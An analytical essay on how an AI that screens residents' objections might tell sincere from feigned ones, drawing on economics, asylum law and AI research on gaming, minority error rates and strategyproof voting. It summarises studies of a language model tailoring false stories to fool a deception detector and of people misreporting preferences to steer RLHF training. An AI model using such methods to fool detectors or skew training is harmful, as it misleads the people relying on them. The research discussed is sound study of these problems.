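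Suppose one resident would naturally complain six times and never exaggerates. Another would naturally complain twice but adds four complaints once complaints count. Both now complain six times, and the AI can't tell which of them minds the noise more. If everybody added four, the AI could subtract four from each total. It can't do that here because people differ in how many they add.

Frankel and Kartik found that as the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about how well they can game the system and less about what they would do if they had no reason to game it. Additional observers can make this worse. If an insurer also began to use the complaint records, residents would have another reason to inflate their complaints, and the AI would learn less from the records.

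In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), the same two economists propose giving such data less weight. If the AI halves the weight it gives complaints, each extra complaint gains the second resident half as much, so in their model she adds two instead of four. The totals are then six and four, and the AI can again tell the residents apart.

The model behind this is short. A person's observed action is

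x = η + mβγ

where η is her natural action, γ is her gaming ability, m is how easy the data are to manipulate, and β is the weight the decision-maker gives to x when estimating η. In one of Frankel and Kartik's examples, m is 1, and natural action and gaming ability vary equally and independently. If nobody gamed, the right weight would be 1. An AI that started there, noticed the gaming, re-estimated the weight, and repeated this would settle at about 0.68, where the weight matches what the data are then worth. But the best weight is lower still, at about 0.59. Reducing it slightly from 0.68 costs almost nothing in fit, because 0.68 is the best use of the data that people are producing, while the reduction in gaming is immediate.

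Their formula gives the size of the benefit. On a scale where ignoring the data gives an average squared error of 1, the naive weight also gives 1, even after correcting for the average amount of gaming. A weight of 0.68 reduces the error to 0.32, and a weight of 0.59 reduces it to 0.29. Most of the improvement therefore comes from allowing for gaming at all.

The last step is also hard to keep to. At a weight of 0.59 people game less, so the data become more reliable and seem to justify a weight of 0.74. If the AI then raises the weight, the gaming returns. An AI that retrained on every year's disputes would probably drift back to 0.68, so it would need to keep the weight fixed even when the data seem to justify a higher one. The model covers estimates that vary by degree, but dismissing an objection is a yes-or-no decision. A rough equivalent would be a limit on how far any easily faked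 cue can move the probability of feigning.

A measure can predict better when the stakes are higher. *Stakes and Signals* compared similar students who took the same test either as a school accountability exam, with little at stake for them, or as an admission exam to Brazil's top universities. The gap in scores between rich and poor students was wider on the admission exam, which is consistent with wealthier students preparing for it. Yet scores on the admission exam better predicted how students did at university.

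Preparing for an exam may build skills that also help at university. Practice at feigning objections doesn't make them more sincere, so the result gives little reassurance about feigners. But sincere objectors could also prepare. A resident who knows that the AI looks for evidence of disturbed sleep might start a diary of when the vans wake her, which would give the AI better evidence than if she hadn't known about the test.

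### How hard is each cue to imitate?

Choices a resident made before she knew about the screening are the hardest to fake, since she can't change them. Later choices are easier to fake when they cost less. To look sensitive to noise, she could pay 20 a month more for a quieter flat, but that would cost 240 a year, too much to spend for a chance of getting 50. She could more easily join a campaign for quieter streets, which costs nothing.

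Hiding a preference is easier than imitating a different one. The engineer Vikram Krishnamurthy and his co-authors have studied how to hide the objectives of radars that adapt their signals to what they are tracking. An adversary can probe such a radar, record its responses, and use Afriat's revealed-preference test to infer its objective. According to *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021), the radar can prevent this by deliberately performing worse than it could. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea to decision-makers in general. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) reports numerical examples in which minor losses in performance masked the radar's objective significantly.

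A resident makes far fewer relevant choices than a radar, and moving house is not a minor loss. The 2021 and 2022 papers also leave open what happens when the observer knows that the other side may be hiding something, as an AI that screens objections would. However, a feigner may only need to hide. If the AI dismisses an objection only when it is 95% sure that it is insincere, she can avoid dismissal without looking sincere, as long as she doesn't leave strong evidence of insincerity.

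People may also hide their preferences for reasons unrelated to any objection. In *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014) imagine Alice, who prefers one political blog but reads another to hide her views from someone she knows is watching. They assume that she always prefers to reveal less and that what she would choose in private is stable. Even so, they prove that any record of her choices is compatible with any ranking of the options, given suitable concerns about privacy. This is true even if the observer decides which options she can choose from.

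This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result about wants and planning, and further assumptions help here too. If Alice's concern for privacy leads her to subtract a fixed penalty from an option's value for each preference that choosing it reveals, then some records contradict the model and an observer can learn from them. But the problem still affects sincere objectors in practice. A resident who doesn't want the AI to know about her insomnia might buy her sleeping pills with cash, which would remove the best evidence that her objection to the vans is sincere.

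Willingness to pay a fee is the cue that stays most reliable once people know about it. A fee higher than a feigner's possible gain still deters her when she knows why the AI charges it, and paying it only works as a signal if people know the AI treats it as evidence. Waiting is easier to exploit. If residents discover that the AI believes anyone who holds out for four rounds, feigners will hold out for exactly four rounds whenever they expect to gain more than they lose from the delay.

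To fake consistency, a resident has to object even when she gains nothing by it at the time. Suppose the landlord asks whether anyone minds a neighbour's late-night workshop. She doesn't mind, but she objects because her answer may support a later claim for money. She gives up almost nothing by objecting, while the neighbour loses his workshop. A sincere resident has a similar incentive. She might have put up with the workshop out of kindness, but now she objects in case the AI later counts her agreement against her. Screening for consistency could therefore produce more objections, including to proposals that nobody minds much.

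Stated reasons are the easiest cue to fake, particularly now that chatbots write many of them. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) used a language model to tailor false stories to deceive a particular judge. Software told true stories from false ones 51% of the time when the false ones were tailored to deceive it, compared with 63% to 78% when they were tailored to deceive a different judge.

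Removing the stated ground for an objection is a test that's harder to game than judging the wording, but a feigner can prepare for it by choosing a ground that the AI can't remove, such as a general distrust of the energy company. She can also learn not to ask for a parking space. But if the AI only offers remedies for the harm that people describe, she won't get the space by hiding that she wants it, so the AI could publish that policy without weakening it.

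### Sincere people adapt too

People with nothing to hide also behave differently when they think an AI is judging them. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran twelve studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applying for a job, a college place or membership of a research pool. Participants who expected an AI assessor presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than those who expected a human one.

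One study also included a group who described themselves without any mention of assessment. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how analytically they approach tasks at 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. The AI group's ratings were therefore further from how people describe themselves when nothing is at stake. The differences are modest, but they could change decisions. If an employer had required a score above 6, 27% of the participants would have qualified only when they expected an AI assessor.

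The shift in how people presented themselves came from a belief that AI values analytical qualities most, which may be wrong about any particular system. When Goergen and colleagues asked participants to think of reasons their expectations might be wrong, people presented themselves much as they did to a human assessor. When participants were asked to explain why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, the shift reversed. Telling participants that an AI would handle the first stages and a person would make the final decision reduced the shift but didn't eliminate it.

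The participants in these studies weren't objecting to anything, but the same pattern could easily harm sincere objectors. Suppose a resident hasn't slept properly for weeks. She might tell a neighbour that she cries from tiredness, but send an AI a table of decibel readings because she thinks it will give more weight to facts. In the devil's advocate interviews described earlier, passion helped distinguish truth tellers from liars. If sincere people tone down their feelings for an AI, it could mistake their restraint for a lack of concern. Participants in one of the studies also played down ethical and social considerations when they expected an AI to assess them, so a resident with a moral objection might leave out her main reason.

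A second line of research concerns refusals, which are closer to objections. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 participants responded to offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. About half knew their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group refused more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the other participants did, but not more of the fair ones.

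In a second experiment, people who would never encounter the AI they were training behaved the same way, which suggests that the refusals were not an attempt to get better offers from it later. Refusing an unfair offer could cost participants at most 15 cents, because they received only 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round.

These extra refusals are neither clearly sincere nor clearly strategic. The participants would apparently have accepted the same offers if no AI had been learning from them, which makes their refusals look feigned. But those in the second experiment couldn't gain anything for themselves by refusing. An AI that learns from refusals under the unanimity rule might get similar refusals from residents who would otherwise accept the proposal but want to teach the AI to treat people better.

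The change can also outlast its cause. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game. When participants came back and learned that their answers would no longer train anything, those who had previously trained an AI still refused more often. This is a problem for any method that compares a resident's objection with what she does when she has nothing to gain by objecting. If screening has made her more inclined to refuse in general, the comparison no longer shows what she would have wanted without screening.

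The participants' motives are unclear. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers didn't ask about them, and one suggested that people may simply have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested this by having people train an AI that would later respond to proposals. Participants could earn more, now and later, if they accepted unfair offers and taught the AI to do the same. They still refused, so an AI that assumed every unexpected refusal was carefully calculated would often be wrong.

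### Should the AI keep its criteria secret?

Secrecy would keep the test in the first column of the table for longer. Companies have acted on this reasoning. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* reports that when retailers manipulated Google's search results and asked for more openness about how it ranks pages, Google became less open. Cummings and colleagues suggest that observers also have a reason to hide the fact that they are watching, because people's choices are more informative when they don't know they are being watched.

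Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping a classifier secret isn't a robust solution, because information about it can leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. Neighbours who share a courtyard would have many chances to do this. If two of them send similar objections and the AI dismisses only one, they can compare what else they did. After a few proposals, some residents will have a fairly good idea of what the AI looks for.

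If the screening rule is secret, residents with many friends in the building, or with a lawyer, will probably work it out first. Secrecy could therefore widen the differences in people's ability to game the rule, and in Frankel and Kartik's model such differences make behavior less informative. Gaming may be easier to correct for when the rule is published and everyone games it to a similar degree than when it is secret and only a few people understand it.

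Secrecy also leaves sincere people guessing what the AI favours, and Goergen and colleagues' participants seem to have acted on such a guess. A short statement that the AI doesn't favour technical language might persuade the tired resident to describe her nights in her own words. Goergen and colleagues point out that laws such as the European Union's AI Act require organisations to tell people about AI assessment in high-risk uses, including how it reaches decisions, but they don't claim to know how this information would change behaviour.

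The strongest reason to publish what the AI counts as evidence is that people can't contest evidence they don't know about. For example, a resident who rented the noisier of two flats because the quieter one was already taken could easily explain this to the AI, but only if she knew it was counting her choice against her.

The AI could keep its criteria secret except from people whose objections it is about to dismiss. The resident could then explain about the flat, but her neighbours would learn something about the test from each such explanation. Alternatively, the AI could publish what kinds of evidence it uses but not how much each counts. People faking an objection would then know what to fake but not how much, and some would overdo it or give up. A sincere resident could still correct a mistake about her flat, but she couldn't check whether the AI had given the flat too much weight.

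How useful it is to keep the test secret depends on how sure the AI must be before it dismisses an objection. In the example with 100 objectors, the test's flags were right 65% of the time even before anyone learned how it worked, so an AI that had to be 95% sure couldn't have dismissed anybody on a flag alone. Secrecy would have protected a test too weak to act on and denied the resident in the noisy flat her chance to explain. Charging a fee or offering only remedies that match the stated harm doesn't depend on secrecy. Neither would a strategyproof rule, under which nobody could gain by misreporting what they want.

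## Whose sincere objections are most likely to be dismissed?

A test of sincerity can have a low error rate across everyone who objects and still make many of its mistakes about a small group, particularly one whose members want things few other people want.

Suppose (with invented figures) that an AI manages many buildings and receives 4,400 objections in a year, 4,000 from people with common values and 400 from people with rare ones. In each group, 10% of objections are feigned, and the AI's test flags 75% of those. The test also wrongly flags 10% of the sincere objections from people with common values and 30% of those from people with rare values.

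| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections | 4,000 | 400 | 4,400 |
| Feigned and flagged | 300 | 30 | 330 |
| Sincere and flagged | 360 | 108 | 468 |
| Flags that are wrong | 55% | 78% | 59% |

The two groups bluff equally often, so the difference comes entirely from the test. Taken alone, the last column shows that the test flags 12% of sincere objectors, which is close to the majority's rate. If the AI treated all flags alike, it would give a flagged minority objector a 41% chance of bluffing, when the true figure is 22%.

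### Why a rare value can look like a bluff

Suppose an AI proposes to replace a building's keys with electronic locks. One resident's religion forbids her to operate electrical devices on the Sabbath, so for one day a week she couldn't open her front door. If she refused for this reason, an AI that had never come across the practice would probably doubt her sincerity.

Suppose 2 residents in 1,000 sincerely oppose electronic locks and 10 in 1,000 would feign an objection to any popular proposal. If the AI knows nothing else about a resident who objects, there is an 83% chance that her objection is feigned. But if the AI knew that she belonged to a community in which half the members oppose electronic locks and 1% of the other half would feign an objection, the chance would be only 1%. Knowing this matters most when a proposal is very popular, because the few people who sincerely oppose it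 tend to have unusual reasons.

An AI that learned from most people's preferences may well lack such knowledge. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which are programs that predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. On one dataset, a standard reward model was right 79% of the time about users with common preferences but only 31% of the time about users with rare ones, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Two models that also used information about each user did little or no better for the second group, at 31% and 34%.

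Training can narrow the gap. Zhao and colleagues first trained a separate model for each group, then trained a single model to imitate them all. This raised accuracy for the rare preferences to 74% and left it at 79% for the common ones. But the method needs training examples from people with the rare preferences, and labels that identify them.

A model can also describe a population well on average while failing to identify who in it is different. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) had language models answer survey questions about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust as members of up to 687 demographic groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median score for how closely the answers matched each group's real ones was about 0.83. The median score for how well the answers reflected which groups resembled each other was about 0.06. An AI with this weakness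 might predict fairly well how many residents would accept the locks, but be poor at predicting which ones wouldn't.

The resident also uses a phone six days a week. If the AI treats "using electronics" as a single category, she looks inconsistent, as Eddie Thomas did to the Indiana court. Most people wouldn't call a vegetarian who eats eggs inconsistent, because they are used to that distinction, but fewer people know the one the resident draws.

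Being the only objector can count against her too. One of the trust-scoring methods that Sarker and colleagues tested penalised agents for refusing when few others did. This makes some sense because a lone refuser has more bargaining power under a unanimity rule than one of several. But if the AI already doubts her because few people oppose the locks, penalising her for being alone would count the same fact twice.

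She will probably also have to object more often than her neighbours. Abrams (2019) cites a finding that most cases under America's Religious Freedom Restoration Act involve prisoners, asylum seekers or people with minority beliefs. People with common beliefs presumably need fewer exemptions because ordinary rules already suit them. If mistakes are independent and occur at the rates in the table, someone who sincerely objects to five proposals has a 41% chance of being flagged at least once if she belongs to the majority and an 83% chance if she belongs to the minority. An AI that treated frequent objections as a sign of strategy would widen this gap.

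### Reasons that don't fit a familiar form

If an AI summarises objections before judging them, it may leave out unusual reasons. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising 1,000 Americans' opinions about tariffs. Scores for how well the summaries represented people, on a scale from 0 to 1, were up to 0.08 lower for those who thought their opinion differed from most Americans' than for everyone else.

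The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual reasoning, such as the view that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. The summaries represented these less well too, by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 for groups picked at random. The gaps are small, and the scores came from a program whose ratings agreed only moderately with people's. Still, leaving out an unusual reason may hardly affect a summary of 1,000 opinions even if it is the only reason one resident has.

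Fewer than one in ten people appeared in both groups. People with unusual reasoning mostly didn't realise it was unusual, so they had no reason to explain it at greater length. The resident might similarly write "I couldn't get in on Saturdays" and assume anyone would understand.

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker named two ways of failing such a person. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Fricker's main example is from *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury refuses to believe Tom Robinson, a black man falsely accused of rape. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when someone can't make an experience understood because the shared concepts for it are missing. For instance, before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women who left a job because of it struggled to say why. An AI with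 no concept of Sabbath rules would put the resident in a similar position, although her own community understands her well.

It is less clear that the AI would commit testimonial injustice. Fricker doesn't count innocent mistakes, and a test can have a high error rate for one group even if nobody is hostile to it, so a defender could say that the 30% in the example is bad luck. That defence gets weaker if somebody has measured the difference in error rates and the AI still treats all flags alike, because resistance to contrary evidence is a large part of what Fricker means by prejudice. In either case, the resident is locked out because the AI disbelieved her about something she knows better than anyone else.

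### Proving who you are to an asylum official

Asylum officials often have to judge an applicant's sincerity with little evidence beyond the applicant's word. In 2014, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled on the cases of three people who had sought asylum in the Netherlands because they feared persecution as homosexuals. The Dutch authorities had rejected their claims because they had not proved their sexual orientation. The court's press release, *Judgment in Joined Cases C-148/13 to C-150/13* (2014), explains that officials may seek confirmation of what an applicant tells them, but only within limits.

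Officials can't decide an asylum claim based on sexual orientation solely on stereotypes, so they can't conclude that an applicant is lying just because he fails to answer questions based on them. They can't ask for details of sexual practices. They also can't disbelieve someone merely because he didn't mention his orientation sooner, since people are often reluctant to discuss it. But the Court didn't rule out stereotypes altogether. *European Justice Court Rules on Gay Asylum Cases from the Netherlands*, from Art Leonard Observations, quotes its remark that questions based on them "may be a useful element" of an assessment.

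Some applicants had offered to take a test or supply films of intimate acts. The Court barred such evidence even from volunteers, partly because it would violate human dignity and wouldn't necessarily prove anything. It also reasoned that if officials accepted films from some applicants, others would feel they had to provide them. An AI that screens objections could create the same pressure. If it readily believed residents who handed over their medical records, those who kept theirs private would look suspicious.

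Stereotyped expectations can hurt people who are unusual even within a minority. Rehaag (2008), in *Patrolling the Borders of Sexual Orientation*, found that sexual minorities in Canada won refugee status about as often as other claimants, but that bisexual claimants were far less successful. He attributes much of this gap to a belief that sexual orientation is innate and fixed, which made officials sceptical of bisexual people's life stories. An error rate for sexual minorities as a whole could have hidden the problem.

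*Experimenting with Credibility in Refugee Adjudication* (Rehaag and Evans Cameron) reports that sexual-minority claims in Canada have generally succeeded more often than average. But when officials refuse one, it is most often because they don't believe the claimant's orientation. In a European survey described in *Radical overhaul required of system for asylum claims* (Ford, 2020), one in three respondents said they had their claim refused because officials didn't believe their orientation or gender identity. These figures don't give the rate of false dismissals, because nobody knows how many of the refused claims were true.

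Sincere applicants also adapt to what officials expect. A research review summarised in Åbo Akademi University's *Asylum claims based on sexual orientation* found that they feel compelled to change how they look and behave to fit Western stereotypes. How much this helps is uncertain. In *An Experimental Test of Stereotype Congruency in Credibility Assessments*, Ekelund, Skrifvars and colleagues (2026) gave 383 participants a realistic asylum file with a photograph edited to make the applicant look more or less like the stereotype. The researchers expected applicants who fitted the stereotype to seem more credible, but the results did not support this.

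### Religious minorities in American courts

According to Religion Clause's *how various religions fare in court* (2006), a study of American federal courts in the 1980s and 1990s found that Jews, Native Americans, Jehovah's Witnesses and other minorities won religious liberty cases about as often as everyone else. Muslims were a possible exception in some kinds of cases. Catholics, who belong to America's largest church, did significantly worse.

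With other factors held constant, Muslims had a 22% chance of winning a free exercise claim from 1996 to 2005, compared with 38% for other claimants. But Heise and Sisk, in *Approaching Equilibrium in Free Exercise of Religion Cases?*, found that from 2006 to 2015 most religions no longer had significantly different success rates.

These figures cover whole cases, and a court can reject a claim without doubting the claimant's sincerity. Some groups may also bring weaker cases than others. Even so, the figures are a reason not to assume that the smallest group always suffers most, or that a group's disadvantage stays the same. An AI's designers would have to keep measuring whom it disbelieves.

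### When proof is harder for some people

Even if an AI understood everyone's values equally well, some people would find it harder to prove theirs. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) extended Hardt and colleagues' model of gaming to two groups, one of which finds it harder to change the features a classifier uses. The burden can be time as well as money, and the same sum can matter more to a poorer person.

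In the earlier example about noise complaints, only residents who would naturally complain at least three times a year were sincere, and being believed was worth 50. Suppose an extra complaint still takes time worth 10 for retired residents, but time worth 20 for residents with two jobs. Retired residents will then add up to four complaints, and residents with two jobs will add at most two.

| Complaints the AI requires | Retired feigners who pass | Sincere residents with two jobs who fail |
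|---|---|---|
| 5 | Those with 1 or 2 complaints | None |
| 6 | Those with 2 complaints | Those with 3 complaints |
| 7 | None | Those with 3 or 4 complaints |

No requirement sorts both groups correctly, and one below five or above seven would only add mistakes. Hu and colleagues proved that in their model, whenever one published rule applies to both groups, any sensible rule wrongly accepts only people who find gaming easier and wrongly rejects only people who find it harder. The AI can choose which mistake to make more often, but it can't change which group each mistake affects.

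Helping the disadvantaged group can leave it worse off. Suppose the AI requires five complaints, so that it never dismisses a sincere objector, and then pays for an assistant who cuts the burden of a complaint from 20 to 12 for residents with two jobs. These residents are now willing to add as many as four complaints, the same as retired residents, so the AI can raise the requirement to seven and judge everyone correctly. But a sincere resident with two jobs and three complaints must now add four instead of two, and gives up time worth 48 instead of 40. A retired resident in the same position gives up 40 instead of 20. Hu and colleagues showed that a subsidy can leave both groups worse off and benefit only whoever runs the classifier. In this example, the neighbours would benefit too, because they would no longer pay retired bluffers.

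The AI could keep the requirement at five after hiring the assistant. Among residents with two jobs, sincere objectors would then spend only 24, but those faking an objection would also start to pass.

### When a minority needs the proposal

If the AI believed every objection, minorities could still lose out, because people with unusual needs also make proposals, and a bluffer can block those. Suppose a resident who uses a wheelchair wants a ramp that is worth 100 to her and 1 to each of her neighbours. A neighbour who refuses and asks for 50 risks losing 1 for the chance of getting 51, so bluffing is worthwhile if it has more than about a 2% chance of success. In the courtyard example, where each resident gained 10, the chance had to be more than one in six.

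People are more willing to bluff about a proposal that mostly helps someone else. If a resident wants a ramp that is worth 100 to her, and two neighbours each ask for 50 to drop their objections, they take all of its value to her. If three do, she goes without the ramp. A rule that makes change difficult isn't neutral between her and her neighbours, because the building's original design, with steps, may already be the source of her problem.

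This is a good argument for having some way to deal with bluffs, but not for accepting a test that wrongly flags 30% of a minority. In the opening example, a flag is stronger evidence about majority objectors (a likelihood ratio of 7.5) than about minority ones (2.5). The AI could use the test mainly on the people it works for, who probably include most of the wheelchair user's neighbours.

### What would make the errors less unequal?

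Whoever runs the AI could start by reporting error rates for each group separately, which would have exposed the 30% error rate. But this requires enough objections whose sincerity is known. With only 20 sincere objectors from a group, a test that wrongly flags 30% of them in the long run would flag three or fewer about 11% of the time, and so could seem much more accurate than it is.

Finding out whose sincere objections are dismissed most also requires knowing who belongs to which group. Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody labels people by how rare their preferences are, and that rare preferences may not follow demographic lines. A breakdown by age, race and religion could therefore miss the people whose reasons the AI understands least.

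The AI could also require stronger evidence before it dismisses someone with rare values. Suppose again that wrongly overriding one sincere objector is as bad as giving in to 19 bluffers, so the AI must be 95% sure an objection is feigned before overriding it. If 10% of objections are feigned, it would need three independent flags against a majority objector and six against a minority one. The standard of proof is the same for both, but the minority objector's case takes more flags because the test is less reliable for that group.

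A cruder alternative is to raise the score at which the test flags minority objectors. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the share of sincere minority members it flags from 30% to 10% would also lower the share of minority feigners it catches from 75% to 47%. About 66% of the minority's flags would still be wrong, compared with 55% of the majority's. Making the flags equally reliable for both groups would mean catching only about 28% of the minority's feigners.

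Either kind of leniency gives feigners a reason to claim a rare value. If one in ten of the 400 majority feigners did so, they would double the number of feigners in the minority group and raise its share of feigned objections from 10% to 18%. Genuine members would then face more suspicion because others had imitated them.

People who share a value can help the AI judge whether an objection based on it is plausible, but a language model imitating them is a poor substitute. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight models rate how polite, intimate or offensive texts were. Without instructions about whom to represent, the models matched White, college-educated raters best. Telling chat-style models to answer as a Black person would moved their ratings further from those of real Black raters.

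The problem was worst for offensiveness, where the models exaggerated group differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments 0.052 higher than the average rater, but telling the models to answer as Black raters raised their scores by 0.080. Telling them to answer as women raised their scores by 0.039, although women's real ratings were almost the same as the average. None of the models was among the most capable available, but the larger models in the study responded no better to such instructions than the smaller ones. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that these prompts shouldn't replace recruiting people from the groups concerned.

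Real members of a group can disagree, as Thomas and his fellow Jehovah's Witness did. If other observant residents say they also couldn't use the electronic locks, that is good evidence that the resident who refused is sincere, but if they say they could, she may just be stricter. Asking them may also expose something she would rather keep private, as it could for an asylum seeker whose community rejects him.

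Asking the objector herself avoids that. In tests for *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best reward models predicted which answer suited a particular user 70% to 75% of the time, while a model given the user's criteria was right about 98% to 99% of the time. The benchmark's answers depended on those criteria, so a large improvement is unsurprising. The users also had no reason to lie about what they wanted, but an objector might.

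Rehaag suggests that refugee officials should pay less attention to claimants' sexual identity and more to the evidence that they were persecuted. An AI could similarly ask what the locks would do to the resident, without trying to measure how devout she is. If they would shut her out one day a week, the AI could offer her a door that also opens with an ordinary key. The key would solve her problem but be worth very little to someone who had invented the objection to get 50.

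## Can rules make it unnecessary to judge sincerity?

Someone who is bluffing has little to gain if the AI offers a remedy such as an ordinary key, and a rule could remove even that gain. An AI that followed such a rule could take every objection at face value, without having to decide whether someone with rare values was telling the truth.

### A fixed proposal

The simplest such rule slightly modifies the unanimity rule. The AI announces a proposal and acts if nobody objects. If anybody objects, it drops the proposal for good, pays nobody, and never proposes another version.

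A resident whose v is the value of the proposal to her doesn't know what her neighbours will do, but there are only two possibilities:

- If somebody else objects, the status quo stays whatever she does, so her answer makes no difference.
- If nobody else objects, her answer decides the matter. Objecting gives her 0, and staying silent gives her v.

If her answer changes the outcome, she does better to object when v is negative and stay silent when v is positive. If it doesn't, she loses nothing by answering the same way. So whatever the others do, objecting exactly when v is negative is never worse than any other strategy and is sometimes better. Game theorists call this a weakly dominant strategy. She also can't exaggerate, because the AI doesn't ask how much she minds.

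The proof fails if the AI might improve its offer. Suppose that when a person objects, the AI returns with an offer worth w to her with probability s, and otherwise drops the proposal. If nobody else objects, objecting gives her s × w on average instead of 0. So if the current proposal is worth a positive amount v to her, she gains by feigning an objection whenever s × w is greater than v. If s is 0, she can't gain by feigning, however much she would like a better offer.

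The AI controls only its own offers. If nine neighbours can collect 50 among themselves and pay the tenth to withdraw her objection before the deadline, she has a reason to bluff even though the AI never bargains. She might also refuse in order to seem difficult before she negotiates next year's rent. A supporter who is certain that somebody else will object loses nothing by objecting too, and might do so out of friendship.

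This rule protects a lone sincere objector as much as any rule can. A resident with v = −30 keeps the status quo without having to explain or prove anything.

### What the AI gives up by never revising

Suppose (with invented figures) that the rebuild would replace her ramp with steps, and that adding a ramp to the plan would lower its value to each of her nine neighbours from 10 to 9 but raise its value to her from −30 to +5. All ten would gain from the revised plan. If the AI's only proposal left out the ramp, they would get nothing.

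The loss grows quickly with the number of people. Suppose each resident independently has a 90% chance of v = +10 and a 10% chance of v = −30. The proposal is worth 6 per person on average, but the chance that nobody opposes it is 35% among ten residents and about 1 in 38,000 among a hundred.

The AI can reduce the loss by improving the proposal before it fixes the terms. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) compares voting rules when somebody chooses the proposal with the vote in mind, and finds that voters often do better under unanimity because the proposer then offers more. But the AI has to learn what people want. If it asks them, their answers affect the proposal, so they have a reason to exaggerate when they are consulted instead of when they vote.

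People may also doubt that the AI will keep its promise not to revise, since breaking it would often help everyone. Once the resident has objected to the steps, an AI that cares about her and her neighbours has a strong reason to propose a ramp instead. Residents who expect this will treat the first proposal as an opening offer. Requiring a delay before the next version helps only a little, because a bluffer loses much less by waiting than the 50 she hopes to gain.

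Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, analyse a proposer who can't commit to stop revising proposals. This gives the person with the veto a reason to feign objections. In some equilibria, the proposer concedes so quickly that the person with the veto gets almost exactly what she wants, unless her wishes are extreme.

Their main result is more encouraging for the proposer. Suppose the AI, acting for the neighbours, wants to turn a whole lawn into a vegetable garden, and one resident can veto any plan. Her ideal is a garden covering either 40% or 70% of the lawn, and the AI doesn't know which. She judges a plan by how far it is from her ideal, and having no garden counts as 0%. If her ideal is 40%, she will accept anything up to 80%. If it is 70%, she would accept even 100%, but would rather have 80%. So if her ideal is 70% and everyone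 expects the AI to settle for 80% after a refusal, she will refuse 100%, even though she prefers it to no garden.

The AI can avoid this by first proposing slightly less than 40%. A resident whose ideal is 40% accepts, because she could hardly do better. One whose ideal is 70% prefers to wait for 100%, which is slightly closer to what she wants. If the resident refuses, the AI knows her ideal is 70% and can credibly insist on 100%. Ali and colleagues call this leapfrogging. With these figures, it beats offering 80% straight away only if the AI thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that her ideal is 70%.

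Leapfrogging depends on people wanting different amounts of garden. It doesn't work with cash, because everybody prefers more of it, and a bluffer would take any sum meant for a sincere objector. It also depends on expectations. Ali and colleagues find that if both sides expect the proposer to give way, he can end up worse off than if he could make only one final offer.

### When there are more than two options

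An AI that can revise its proposal has at least three options, such as the original playground, a quieter playground, and no playground. A resident who prefers them in that order has no reason to lie if the AI would build the original. But her neighbour, who likes the quieter playground best and the original second, might claim to prefer no playground to the original, to get the AI to compromise on the quieter one.

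No reasonable voting rule removes every incentive like this. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a strategyproof voting rule either always picks one particular person's favourite or only ever chooses between the same two options (summarised in Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A fixed proposal falls under the second case because the AI can only act or do nothing. The theorem assumes that people might rank the options in any order, and in its original form it doesn't cover rules that use payments or chance.

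Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots in which people compare pairs of outputs and a system learns their preferences from the answers. In one of their examples, two people each care about a different feature. Option a scores ½ on both features, while option b scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. If both people are honest, a is worth 1 in total and b is worth ¾, so the system picks a. Suppose the first person doesn't mind the second feature but claims to dislike it as much as she likes her own. Her claim cancels out the other person's liking for it, the apparent value of a falls to ½, and the system picks b. She gets ¾ instead of ½, and the other person gets nothing.

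Preventing strategic misreporting completely can greatly reduce the total benefit people receive. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k people, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best policy's total benefit in the worst case, or a tenth with ten people. A method that follows one person does badly when the others want something else entirely, and one that chooses between two fixed options does badly when nobody values either. The worst case needn't be typical, since following one person works well when everyone wants much the same thing.

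One partial solution is to use the median. Suppose nine residents each name a closing time for the courtyard, and the AI picks the middle answer. If that answer is 10 p.m., a resident who wants 9 p.m. can't make it earlier by saying 6 p.m., because 9 p.m. is already earlier than the median. She could only make it later, by naming a time after 10. The median is strategyproof here because everybody has one ideal time and likes other times less the further they are from it.

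To extend this to many features, the method estimates from each person's comparisons how much weight she gives each feature, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature and chooses the policy that does best on the most pessimistic estimates within those margins. Errors in the estimates leave some room for gaming, but the bound on what a person can gain from it halves when everyone answers four times as many comparisons. With enough people and comparisons, the policy approaches the best one.

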